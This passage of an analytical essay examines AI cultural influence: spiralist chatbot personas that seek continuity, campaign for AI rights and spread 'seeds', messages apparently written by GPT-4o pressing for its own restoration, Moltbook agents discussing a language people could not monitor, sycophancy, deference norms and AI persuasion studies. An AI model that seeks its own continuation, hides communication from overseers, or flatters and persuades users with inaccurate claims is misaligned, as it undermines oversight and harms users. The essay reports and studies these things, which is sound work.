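| Future training data | To upload a text once | Very high |
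| Direct exchange between AI systems | Nothing | No limit from this source |

The last route barely existed in the cases Lopez studied. People copied and pasted the messages between personas, even in the base64 conversation, which they probably couldn't read.

One commenter on Douglas's essay objects that none of this evolves in Darwin's sense, because training determines how a model behaves and models don't reproduce with small errors. This is true of the models but less so of seeds and spores, which people copy and adapt. Another commenter points out that an AI system could improve a message by predicting how readers will respond, without waiting for selection. Douglas thinks much of the improvement will still come from trial and error, but says he is very unsure.

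### Douglas's predictions after the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Douglas made predictions that he said could be tested in late 2026. The most important event since then has been the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model in which Lopez thinks the vast majority of cases began. OpenAI first removed it on 7 August 2025, but after protests restored it for paying subscribers within five days of the removal. OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

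TechRepublic, which also relies on The Verge, reports that Spiralist posts fell sharply after the February withdrawal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day by then, so much of the posting must have come from a very small group who had stayed with the old model. About half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active on the subject in August 2026. In March she had written that about half had stopped since the previous August, so either the number had hardly changed or both articles repeat a single estimate.

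This counts against the idea that the pattern moves freely between models, because removing one model should have made less difference if transfer worked well. Users did transfer personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, often with a spore, and Lopez says newer models can still produce them. But a commenter on Douglas's essay took the end of GPT-4o as the clearest evidence that the behaviour came from how OpenAI had trained that model.

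Douglas's own predictions have had mixed results:

- **Separate strains.** He expected distinct variants for different platforms, audiences and routes. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, he said, that would be evidence against strong selection. Press accounts from August 2026 still describe one movement with one vocabulary, which counts against him. But Lopez treats alchemical symbols as a good sign that such a persona is present, and anyone who follows the accounts she found that way could miss a strain that looked different. Douglas also warned that if few people were affected, there might be too few generations for strains to separate.
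- **Lasting behaviour, changing imagery.** He expected the search for continuity, the campaigning for AI rights and the spreading of seeds to last, while spirals and alchemical symbols would be more likely to drift or be replaced. Those behaviours were widespread and some of them continue, but so does the spiral. He did allow that spirals might turn out to help the pattern spread.
- **Evasion of countermeasures.** If companies suppressed these personas, he expected subtler ones within months. Withdrawing a whole model is a poor test of this, because no disguise would have got around it. The coded messages that Lopez found came earlier.
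- **A split between mild and severe harm.** He expected more very mild cases, continued severe ones and fewer in between. Severe cases certainly exist. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. But a study of delusional conversations can't show how many mild ones there are.

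Douglas also said that it would count against his approach if single personas used several routes at once. Lopez had already described dyads that founded forums, spread seeds and wrote for future training data. So far, the comparison with parasites has described spiralism better than it has predicted what happened to it.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Protests in August 2025 brought GPT-4o back, a more visible effect than any manifesto had. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that the model had clearly written many of the messages asking him to restore it. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had gained such loyal defenders by luck, but later became less sure.

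Most of what users said has a simpler explanation. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) quotes people who had lost a creative partner or a companion, or who resented having no choice. It also describes research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who studied 1,482 posts on X from the first wave of protest. Posts that called the change "forced" or "imposed" contained twice as many claims about rights, consent and autonomy. These claims were mainly complaints about OpenAI's power over its customers.

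A second campaign gathered more than 20,000 signatures but could not stop GPT-4o's withdrawal in February. It was still going in October, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as an archive. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that he did not ask for the training data or the methods behind the model.

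All of this can be explained without Spiralism. People defended a product that made them feel understood, and they changed a company's decision, at least for six months. If that happened often, companies would keep the models that users were most attached to, whether or not the attachment was good for the users. This would support premise 3 in a less dramatic but more plausible form than a self-spreading cult.

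### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic described a related pattern in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. When the company let two copies of the model talk without a task, nearly all of the conversations turned to consciousness. Most then moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and eventually strings of emojis or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones. CivAI quotes one exchange in which rows of spiral emojis surround lines about gratitude.

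Lopez thinks this is the same phenomenon as spiralism, and the shared imagery supports her view. Anthropic's training data for the model ended in March 2025, just before the boom on Reddit, so it's unlikely that one caused the other. No person was present to ask for mysticism or enjoy it, so human demand can't be the whole explanation. The result resembles the chains of retelling in which models drift toward their own preferences.

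However, nothing passed from one conversation to the next. Each pair of copies started again and ended up with roughly the same themes. Bliss is therefore good evidence that models have a bias toward certain content, but it isn't a cultural variant that spreads. The copies also didn't recruit anyone, whereas spiral personas urged their users to find converts.

### Moltbook and Crustafarianism

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a site like Reddit where AI agents post to one another and people are only supposed to watch. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* reports that within four days the site had 1.5 million registered accounts, more than 62,000 posts and 2.3 million comments. An agent called RenBot then declared itself "The Shellbreaker"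 and announced a lobster-themed religion. Other agents discussed inventing a language that people could not monitor.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. At most about 4 per cent of the accounts had written a post, and that assumes no account wrote more than one. The security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of almost 90 each, and that the site had no reliable way to stop a person from posting as an agent. Owners can also give their agents a personality through instructions (NPR, 2026), so an owner could get an agent to found a religion even if the agent wrote all the scripture itself.

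Ning Li looked for signs of this in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The software wakes agents on a schedule, so agents left to themselves tend to post at regular intervals, while a person's prompting makes the timing irregular. Li traced the site's best-known stories, including the religion, back to the accounts that started them and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect guide, since an agent that posts irregularly may still have written its own posts. But the burden of proof is on anyone who says the agents invented the religion unprompted, and even if they did, a few days of lobster jokes would be weak evidence of a lasting culture.

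### Sycophancy, role-play and the appetite for mysticism

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, explains why these beliefs grew once a conversation had started. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the period of flattering chatbots in 2025 an unintentional natural experiment, because many people in spiralist communities say their outlook changed then. It adds that nobody has yet measured the size of any increase. Sycophancy doesn't explain why so many chatbots settled on spirals, but a commenter on Douglas's essay suggested that training for approval might. Vaguely spiritual text is common in training data and some readers respond to it enthusiastically, so a model trained on users' approval could learn to produce it, and later to steer suitable conversations toward it.

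Role-playing would help explain why chatbots from different companies converged on similar themes, since they learn from much the same books and websites. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* says they were probably copying cultish language from their training data. Lopez found that some users were upset to see others posting what they had thought were their own insights, which suggests that many chatbots produced the themes separately. She also induced similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 3 4B, whose training data ended in August 2024, too early for it to have learned the role from spiralist posts. Her prompts may have supplied some of the role, however.

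TechRepublic reports that in Anthropic's research on the "assistant axis", emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity pushed several models away from their usual assistant character, while coding and writing tasks had much less effect. Asking a chatbot what it truly believes may therefore make an unusual answer more likely.

The appetite for mysticism explains why people kept going and told others. *Spiralism* (Jacobs, 2026) reports psychiatrist Joe Pierre's view that this is an ELIZA effect and not a real religion or cult. ELIZA was a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, and some users believed it understood them. Lopez also rejects the word "cult", because the AI systems aren't coordinating and people organise themselves around them. In February 2025, before the boom, Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025)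 had already described devotees who believed they had found mythological beings inside language models and had their own cryptocurrency token.

A commenter on Lopez's post argued that her comparison with parasites left out what users believed. In the same way, describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches would leave out that Christians think it is true. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and in danger has an ordinary moral reason to post on its behalf. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Others thought the chatbot had only reinforced a feeling that was already there.

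The three explanations are more convincing together than any one is alone. Models seem to adopt a mystical style easily, GPT-4o's training probably made this more likely, and some users were looking for something like it. If so, premise 3 holds in the limited sense that a model's tendencies and a company's objective helped spread ideas nobody had planned. Much of the pattern disappeared along with one model, which is evidence against the stronger claim that it can sustain itself.

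Training data could still change this, since each article about spiralism gives later models more to imitate. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, proposes training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on spiralist text, then asking both neutral questions about the gap between one chat and the next. If only the model trained on that text answered in spiralist terms, transmission would be the better explanation. If both did, filtering the text out of training data, as Lopez recommends, would not remove the tendency.

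## When deferring to AI judgement becomes a norm

Spiralism changed the beliefs of few people. Premise 4 says that people take up the norms and values AI systems spread, which requires some way for the systems to influence ordinary users. The simplest is deference, adopting a judgement because an AI system gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. If enough people deferred on moral questions, any bias in the systems could become a bias of the culture without anyone arguing for it.

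### Evidence, habit, norm and rule

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. One is 45 with a poor chance of recovery, and the other is 78 with a better chance. An AI system recommends giving the bed to the younger patient. This recommendation combines a medical forecast with a value judgement about how much age should count.

A doctor who uses an AI's recommendation as evidence forms her own view, compares the two and tries to find out why they differ. She isn't deferring, even if she changes her mind. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, a post on the blog onepercentrule, quotes an everyday example from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. When he is in conflict with a colleague, he has Claude ask him questions about how that person may be feeling. He then tells the colleague what he and Claude came up with and asks whether it is right. Sometimes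 it isn't, and the colleague can correct him.

Using an AI system becomes a habit if a doctor finds that its judgements usually match hers and stops forming her own before consulting it. She is then deferring to it, but she could go back to her old way of working tomorrow and nobody would mind.

Consulting an AI system becomes a social norm once doctors expect it of one another and might consider a colleague careless for deciding without it. A norm of consulting the system can easily become a norm of obeying it, because a doctor who overrides its recommendation will have to explain herself if her patient dies, while one who follows it probably won't. Liu (2026), a student, writes in *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* that group work used to involve real debate and now comes down to asking ChatGPT for the best way forward. This is one student's impression,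 and it describes a shared habit, which would be a norm if the group resented a member who still wanted to argue.

Finally, the hospital could make a rule that doctors must follow the recommendation or justify any departure from it in writing. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said it did not use the tool to decide what to pay for. A rule binds people most tightly, but a norm may last longer because nobody has the authority to repeal it.

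### When deference is reasonable

Patients often defer to doctors, usually sensibly, and *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deference is not harmful in itself. But it can lead to harm, because doctors control patients' access to medicines and much of what patients understand about their illnesses. For this reason, doctors are trained in ethics, and patient autonomy is a central principle of medicine.

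Deferring to a machine can be just as sensible. If a diagnostic system is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors on their own are right in 80 per cent, patients do better when doctors follow the system, provided its mistakes are no more serious than theirs. Suppose a new disease arrives and the system's accuracy falls to 70 per cent. If doctors still diagnose some patients before looking at its answer, they will notice that they disagree with it more often. If they always follow it, the hospital's records will show perfect agreement before and after the change, so no one can use the agreement rate to judge whether the system is right.

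Deferring to AI about values is riskier than deferring to it about facts, even if the system is equally good at both, because mistakes about values are harder to detect. Doctors can discover a wrong diagnosis from the outcome, since patients who receive the wrong treatment often fail to recover. But whichever of the two intensive-care patients dies, nobody can learn from the death whether age should have counted. People can only test that judgement against someone else's independent judgement, and a norm of deference makes independent judgements rarer.

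Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that when people stop practising a skill and something goes wrong, there may be no human who can fix it, so they have to rely on the system to fix itself. She recommends "strategic friction", which means making people stop and take part at set steps in a process. A hospital could require doctors to record their own choice before they see the system's. This would add time to every case, including the many in which the system was right.

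Some philosophers would object that people reasonably defer on moral questions too, for example to a wise friend. But someone can ask the friend for reasons and see over the years how their advice turns out. An AI system can also give reasons, and a person who examines them is using the system as evidence.

### How a norm can tip

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how a practice can spread through a group whose members watch one another. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to act before that person will, the point where the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the model also applies to the hospital.

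Suppose the hospital has 100 doctors with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The doctor with a threshold of 0 starts following the system without waiting for anyone. The doctor with a threshold of 1 sees her and joins. Two doctors now follow the system, so the doctor with a threshold of 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 follow the system.

A second hospital is identical except that the doctor with a threshold of 1 now has a threshold of 2. The first doctor still defers, but everyone else is waiting for at least two colleagues to do so, and adoption stops at one person. The average threshold is only slightly higher, at 49.51 instead of 49.5. A survey would find almost identical opinions in the two hospitals, although every doctor defers in the first and only one does in the second.

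The model is just as sensitive to refusal. If the doctor with a threshold of 50 decides never to follow the system, the 50 doctors with thresholds from 0 to 49 still do. But the next doctor will follow it only once 51 others have, so half the hospital's doctors never follow it because one person refused. Open dissent can therefore matter a great deal, which is a reason to worry about rules or habits of blame that discourage it.

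Real groups are probably less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior makes the outcome depend less on any one threshold. In the stalled hospital, a second doctor might try the system out of curiosity. The doctors waiting for two colleagues would then join, and the spread would start again. But *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that adoption in a group can also stay low and look stable until it reaches a critical mass, when the group changes quickly.

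Experiments give a rough estimate of that critical mass. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Centola and colleagues found that a group typically switches to a new social convention once 20 to 30 per cent of its members are committed to it. The figure may not apply to deferring to AI, because people usually gain from sharing a convention, such as a common name for something. A doctor gains much less from making the same decisions about beds as her colleagues, unless they would blame her for differing.

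### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of people handing over judgement to a chatbot, covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It treats a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every conversation that passed an initial screening.

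For value judgements, a mild rating meant that the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion on values. Moderate meant regularly letting it settle what was right or wrong. Severe meant systematically outsourcing moral judgement, for example by telling Claude that its ethical guidance was the only guidance they trusted. Anthropic reports these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
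|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 1 conversation in 190 had moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 500,000 such conversations. Rates were much higher for some topics. Between 8 and 10 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms.

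In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, nearly all users had asked Claude for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answer. Claude sometimes described a user's partner as toxic or manipulative without asking what the user wanted from the relationship.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a value judgement or a message that wasn't really theirs, and often regretted it. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training on such ratings could encourage deference, but the researchers found only weak signs of this. When they used one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict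 what people will like, to choose between answers, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and Anthropic says it can't separate these explanations.

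The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a mild case could still be rated moderate. In the December sample, the researchers found no confirmed case of someone adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. Their method could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, so this is weak evidence either way. Most importantly, the study looked at conversations one at a time, so it can show that some users defer, perhaps habitually, but not whether their friends or colleagues expect them to.

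### Experiments on cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how deferring to AI affects people's answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

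In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant available | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone gives a tool one part of a task, such as a sum, and keeps control of the rest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the AI's output replaces a person's judgement or supports it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with access to an AI assistant were more confident than those without it (77 per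 cent compared with 65 per cent), although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the effect, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall. Since people consulted the assistant on only 53 per cent of those puzzles, the drop when they did was probably about 27 points, assuming they would otherwise have done as well as people without an assistant.

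Surrender can be worthwhile. On the same figures, access to the assistant would raise people's average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, assuming they behaved the same way however accurate it was. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring isn't always irrational. But we can calculate this threshold only because the puzzles have known answers, and the intensive-care decision doesn't.

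In another experiment, they paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, but they still followed most of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds a related effect that also persists when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate. In a hospital, this unwillingness could matter more than a wrong answer, because a doctor who admits that she doesn't know can ask someone else.

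### Following moral advice

Experiments on moral questions are smaller and harder to interpret. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the length of lines because everyone else in the room did. In the new version, 165 people considered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that violated generally accepted moral norms. The answers came from a human majority, an AI model that answered briefly, or one that also explained its choices. The model that explained its choices swayed people about as much as the human majority did.

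*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes two earlier results. In one, most participants said they agreed with ChatGPT's advice to sacrifice one person to save five. In the other, people who read AI advice that encouraged dishonesty lied more to earn money.

It isn't clear that these people were deferring. Someone who changes their mind because of an explanation may have weighed it and been persuaded. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Landes and colleagues, who varied the quality of the reasons an AI system gave for its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. It also cites Luettgau and colleagues, whose participants reported following an AI system's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people take AI advice on personal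 matters, but much less that they take it without thinking.

### What people say about trusting AI

Surveys give a very different impression from these experiments. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Nearly three-quarters said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. In a December 2022 Pew survey, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI.

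Psychologists have found similar resistance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the decisions turn out well, but object less if the machine only gives advice. A system that officially only advises the hospital's doctors may therefore meet little opposition, even as they come to follow it every time.

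People's use of AI does not match their stated trust in it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 46 per cent said they were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent used AI regularly. About two-thirds of those who used it at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

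People's attitudes toward AI are still related to how they use it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and followed more of its mistakes. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or never, and they trusted AI much less than the others did. Part of the gap between what people say about AI and how they use it probably comes from the survey questions, which tend to ask about AI in general, while a user has to judge one fluent answer that looks correct.

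Aversion and surrender also seem to occur under different conditions. Dietvorst and his co-authors showed people the model's errors. Most of Shaw and Nave's participants never learned that the assistant had been wrong, and those who did learn this rejected more of its wrong answers. If people become cautious because they see errors, distrust will protect them better in forecasting or diagnosis than in moral questions, where an AI system's mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

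Distrust of AI may also fail to stop a norm of deferring to it, even if few people like the norm. Families who hated footbinding still kept to it. Similarly, a doctor who privately doubts an AI system may follow it because she believes her colleagues trust it, and they may follow it because they believe she trusts it. Asking doctors whether they trust AI wouldn't reveal this, so it would be better to ask whether they would think less of a colleague who decided without it.

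## Whether command of language gives AI command of institutions

An AI system can come to steer a hospital's decisions without holding any office there. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI will go much further and take over law, literature and religion, because these consist of words and AI is becoming better with words than people are. If he is right, norms of deference wouldn't need to spread from doctor to doctor, because AI would control the institutions that set many of a society's norms.

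### Harari's argument from 2023 to 2026

Harari published an early version of this argument in *The Economist* in April 2023. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a critical reply, quotes him asking what will happen when AI "begins producing stories, melodies, laws and religions". He expected chatbots to form intimate relationships with people and use them to change opinions. He also wanted a regulator to require safety tests for new AI tools, as regulators do for medicines.

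In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 discussion with Gardels, Harari used the atom bomb to explain why words matter so much to institutions. He said a brilliant physicist can't build one alone, because she needs miners, builders and farmers, and it takes a shared religion or ideology to get millions of strangers to cooperate. He said this is why nuclear physicists usually take their orders from experts in theology or ideology.

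His most sweeping version came in a talk in Davos, which The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. In the recording, the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. People came to rule the world because words let millions of strangers cooperate, so institutions such as laws and religions are built from words.
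2. AI already puts words in order better than many people do, and will soon do it better still.
3. Therefore "anything made of words will be taken over by AI".

His main example is Judaism, which he says gives ultimate authority to the words in its books and gives people authority only for learning them. No rabbi can remember every Jewish text, but an AI system easily can, so he asks what happens to such a religion when its greatest expert is an AI.

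The conclusion also assumes, though Harari doesn't say so, that whoever handles an institution's words best will control it. He says that there is no evidence so far that AI feels anything, and that people's future place depends on how much they value feelings and wisdom that words can't express. But an institution can also resist a fluent outsider simply because of how it gets its power.

### Why some words have authority

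The philosopher John Searle explained this power in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory, which crumbles until only a line of stones is left. People still treat the line as a boundary, though it now keeps them out only because everyone recognises it as a border. Money, marriages and parliaments work in the same way. Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C", so that a piece of paper counts as money in a particular country. People can recognise an institution without approving of it, just as someone who hates the government can still pay its taxes.

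Searle agrees with much of Harari's first step. In *Making the Social World* (2010), he argued that people create institutions through declarations, such as "the meeting is adjourned" or "I now pronounce you married". But these words work only when the right person says them in the right setting, so an actor who pronounces a couple married on stage does not create a marriage, however well he speaks.

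An AI system that knew every text of Jewish law and reasoned about them without error would be an excellent reference work, but it would have no authority if no Jewish community accepted its rulings. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic debate, contains a story on this point, in which Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven can become ritually impure. Miracles involving a tree, a stream and the walls of the study house support him, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. In the twelfth century Maimonides, a leading authority on Jewish law, wrote that the Talmud itself binds Jews because all Israel accepted it.

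Computers have also been better than rabbis at remembering texts for decades. Bar-Ilan University in Israel began building a searchable collection of rabbinic rulings in the 1960s, and rabbis use it constantly, but no community treats it as a rabbi. A search engine doesn't reason, so this is only a partial test of Harari's example, but it counts against the idea that authority comes from knowing the most texts.

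Likewise, a flawless statute drafted by an AI system is just a document until a parliament passes it. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The text had no legal force until the council voted, which supports Searle. But the councillors, who could have rejected it, didn't notice that ChatGPT had written it, and they might have voted the same way on a more important law.

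Recognition therefore does more to keep humans in an institution's offices than to keep AI from deciding what they say. If a rabbi asks an AI system every question his congregation brings him and reads out the answers, the congregation still recognises only the rabbi, but the rulings come from the AI. The risk is that an institution's human staff keep their positions but defer to AI.

Harari makes a stronger case in his 2024 interview than in his Davos talk because he starts from positions inside institutions. He says that a leading tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah but, inside the American legal system, is more powerful than any lion. He expects "AI bureaucrats" to gain power in the same way, as banks, employers and universities let them decide who gets a loan, a job or a place. This is compatible with Searle, since the lawyer's power depends on courts and the AI system's power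 depends on a bank that acts on its decisions. But the argument has little to do with command of language, because a credit-scoring program can reject a mortgage application without writing anything.

Institutions that delegate this power can in principle take it back, but Harari doubts that they could in practice once AI bureaucrats were working throughout every health service, school system and army. At another Davos session, he called for a "correction mechanism" in case things go wrong, according to *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026). He ended his own talk by asking leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons that could own property and file lawsuits. This question assumes that governments can still refuse recognition. But he thinks that if the United States recognised companies run entirely by AI, other governments would have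 to admit them or cut themselves off from part of the American financial system.

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the Davos talk, suggested that people might keep valuing human authors, as they still value human sprinters even though cars are faster. Harari replied by asking whether an investor would follow a human adviser with a moving life story or an AI adviser who gave better advice. His reply works for investing, because good advice makes money whether or not anyone else recognises the adviser. But a court judgement helps the winner only if the loser, the police and the banks accept it, so a better-argued opinion from a machine that none of them recognises would be useless.

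### Whether words can win recognition

Harari could answer that institutions win recognition through words. In Davos he said that building an army means convincing thousands of strangers to cooperate, and that people do this through ideology and religion. In the 2024 interview he pointed out that perhaps a few thousand people knew of Jesus during his lifetime, while the story about him has since united billions. The church had no recognised authority at first and gained it largely through preaching. An AI system that could persuade people of almost anything might persuade them to recognise its authority.

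This reply has some force, but getting people to recognise a new institution is harder than getting them to agree that it would be better. People accept a banknote or a court largely because they expect others to accept it. If a chatbot convinces someone that a new court would be fairer, that person still has to use the old one until many others change their minds too. As with the doctors who wait for their colleagues, such a change could stall for years or happen quickly. Existing institutions also have budgets, buildings and police. Experiments on persuasion test a necessary part of the reply, but none has yet tested whether AI can get a population to recognise a new authority.

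### How persuasive AI is

The 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to be more persuasive is also the largest test of how far AI can change political opinions. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for an average of nine minutes, then rated it again. On average, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

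Harari's 2023 essay predicted that AI would hone its messages precisely to influence people. The experiments give little support to this. None of the methods for tailoring arguments to a participant's views or background added more than one point. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. But the experiments used short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they don't test his claim about intimacy.

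A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, highly motivated people. Participants exchanged messages with a person or a model about one of ten British policy questions, while a control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, and the best of them could win £1,000.

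| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
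| AI limited to human speed and length | None | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | None | about 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to different groups of human persuaders. A change of that size would decide most referendums if it lasted and only one side could produce it.

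The row for limited AI matters most for Harari's second step. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its usual advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 without limits and 12 with them, so sentence for sentence it may be no better with words than a very good human speaker.

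If AI's advantage comes from how much it can say, the advantage should be smaller where rules limit length. Many courts cap the length of written arguments, and parliaments limit speaking time. Nobody has tested this in a real court or parliament. The limits also wouldn't affect what judges and legislators read online beforehand.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that people's sense that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it was wrong. We therefore can't rely on factual errors to stop someone who uses AI to win support for a bad law or a false prophet.

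The last of the 2026 experiments measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The money was real, but the sum was small and participants had just received it. Giving to a well-known charity is also a much smaller step than obeying a new authority.

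### What happens after the conversation

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted people from the later experiments on opinions, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after their conversations, people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely to give generously than people who had talked to a canvasser.

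People who use chatbots every day could hear the same argument many times, though. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and 40 per cent of the total shift survives until the next one. The shift then settles at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before it. Repetition would maintain the shift but not increase it indefinitely. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people might get bored or suspicious.

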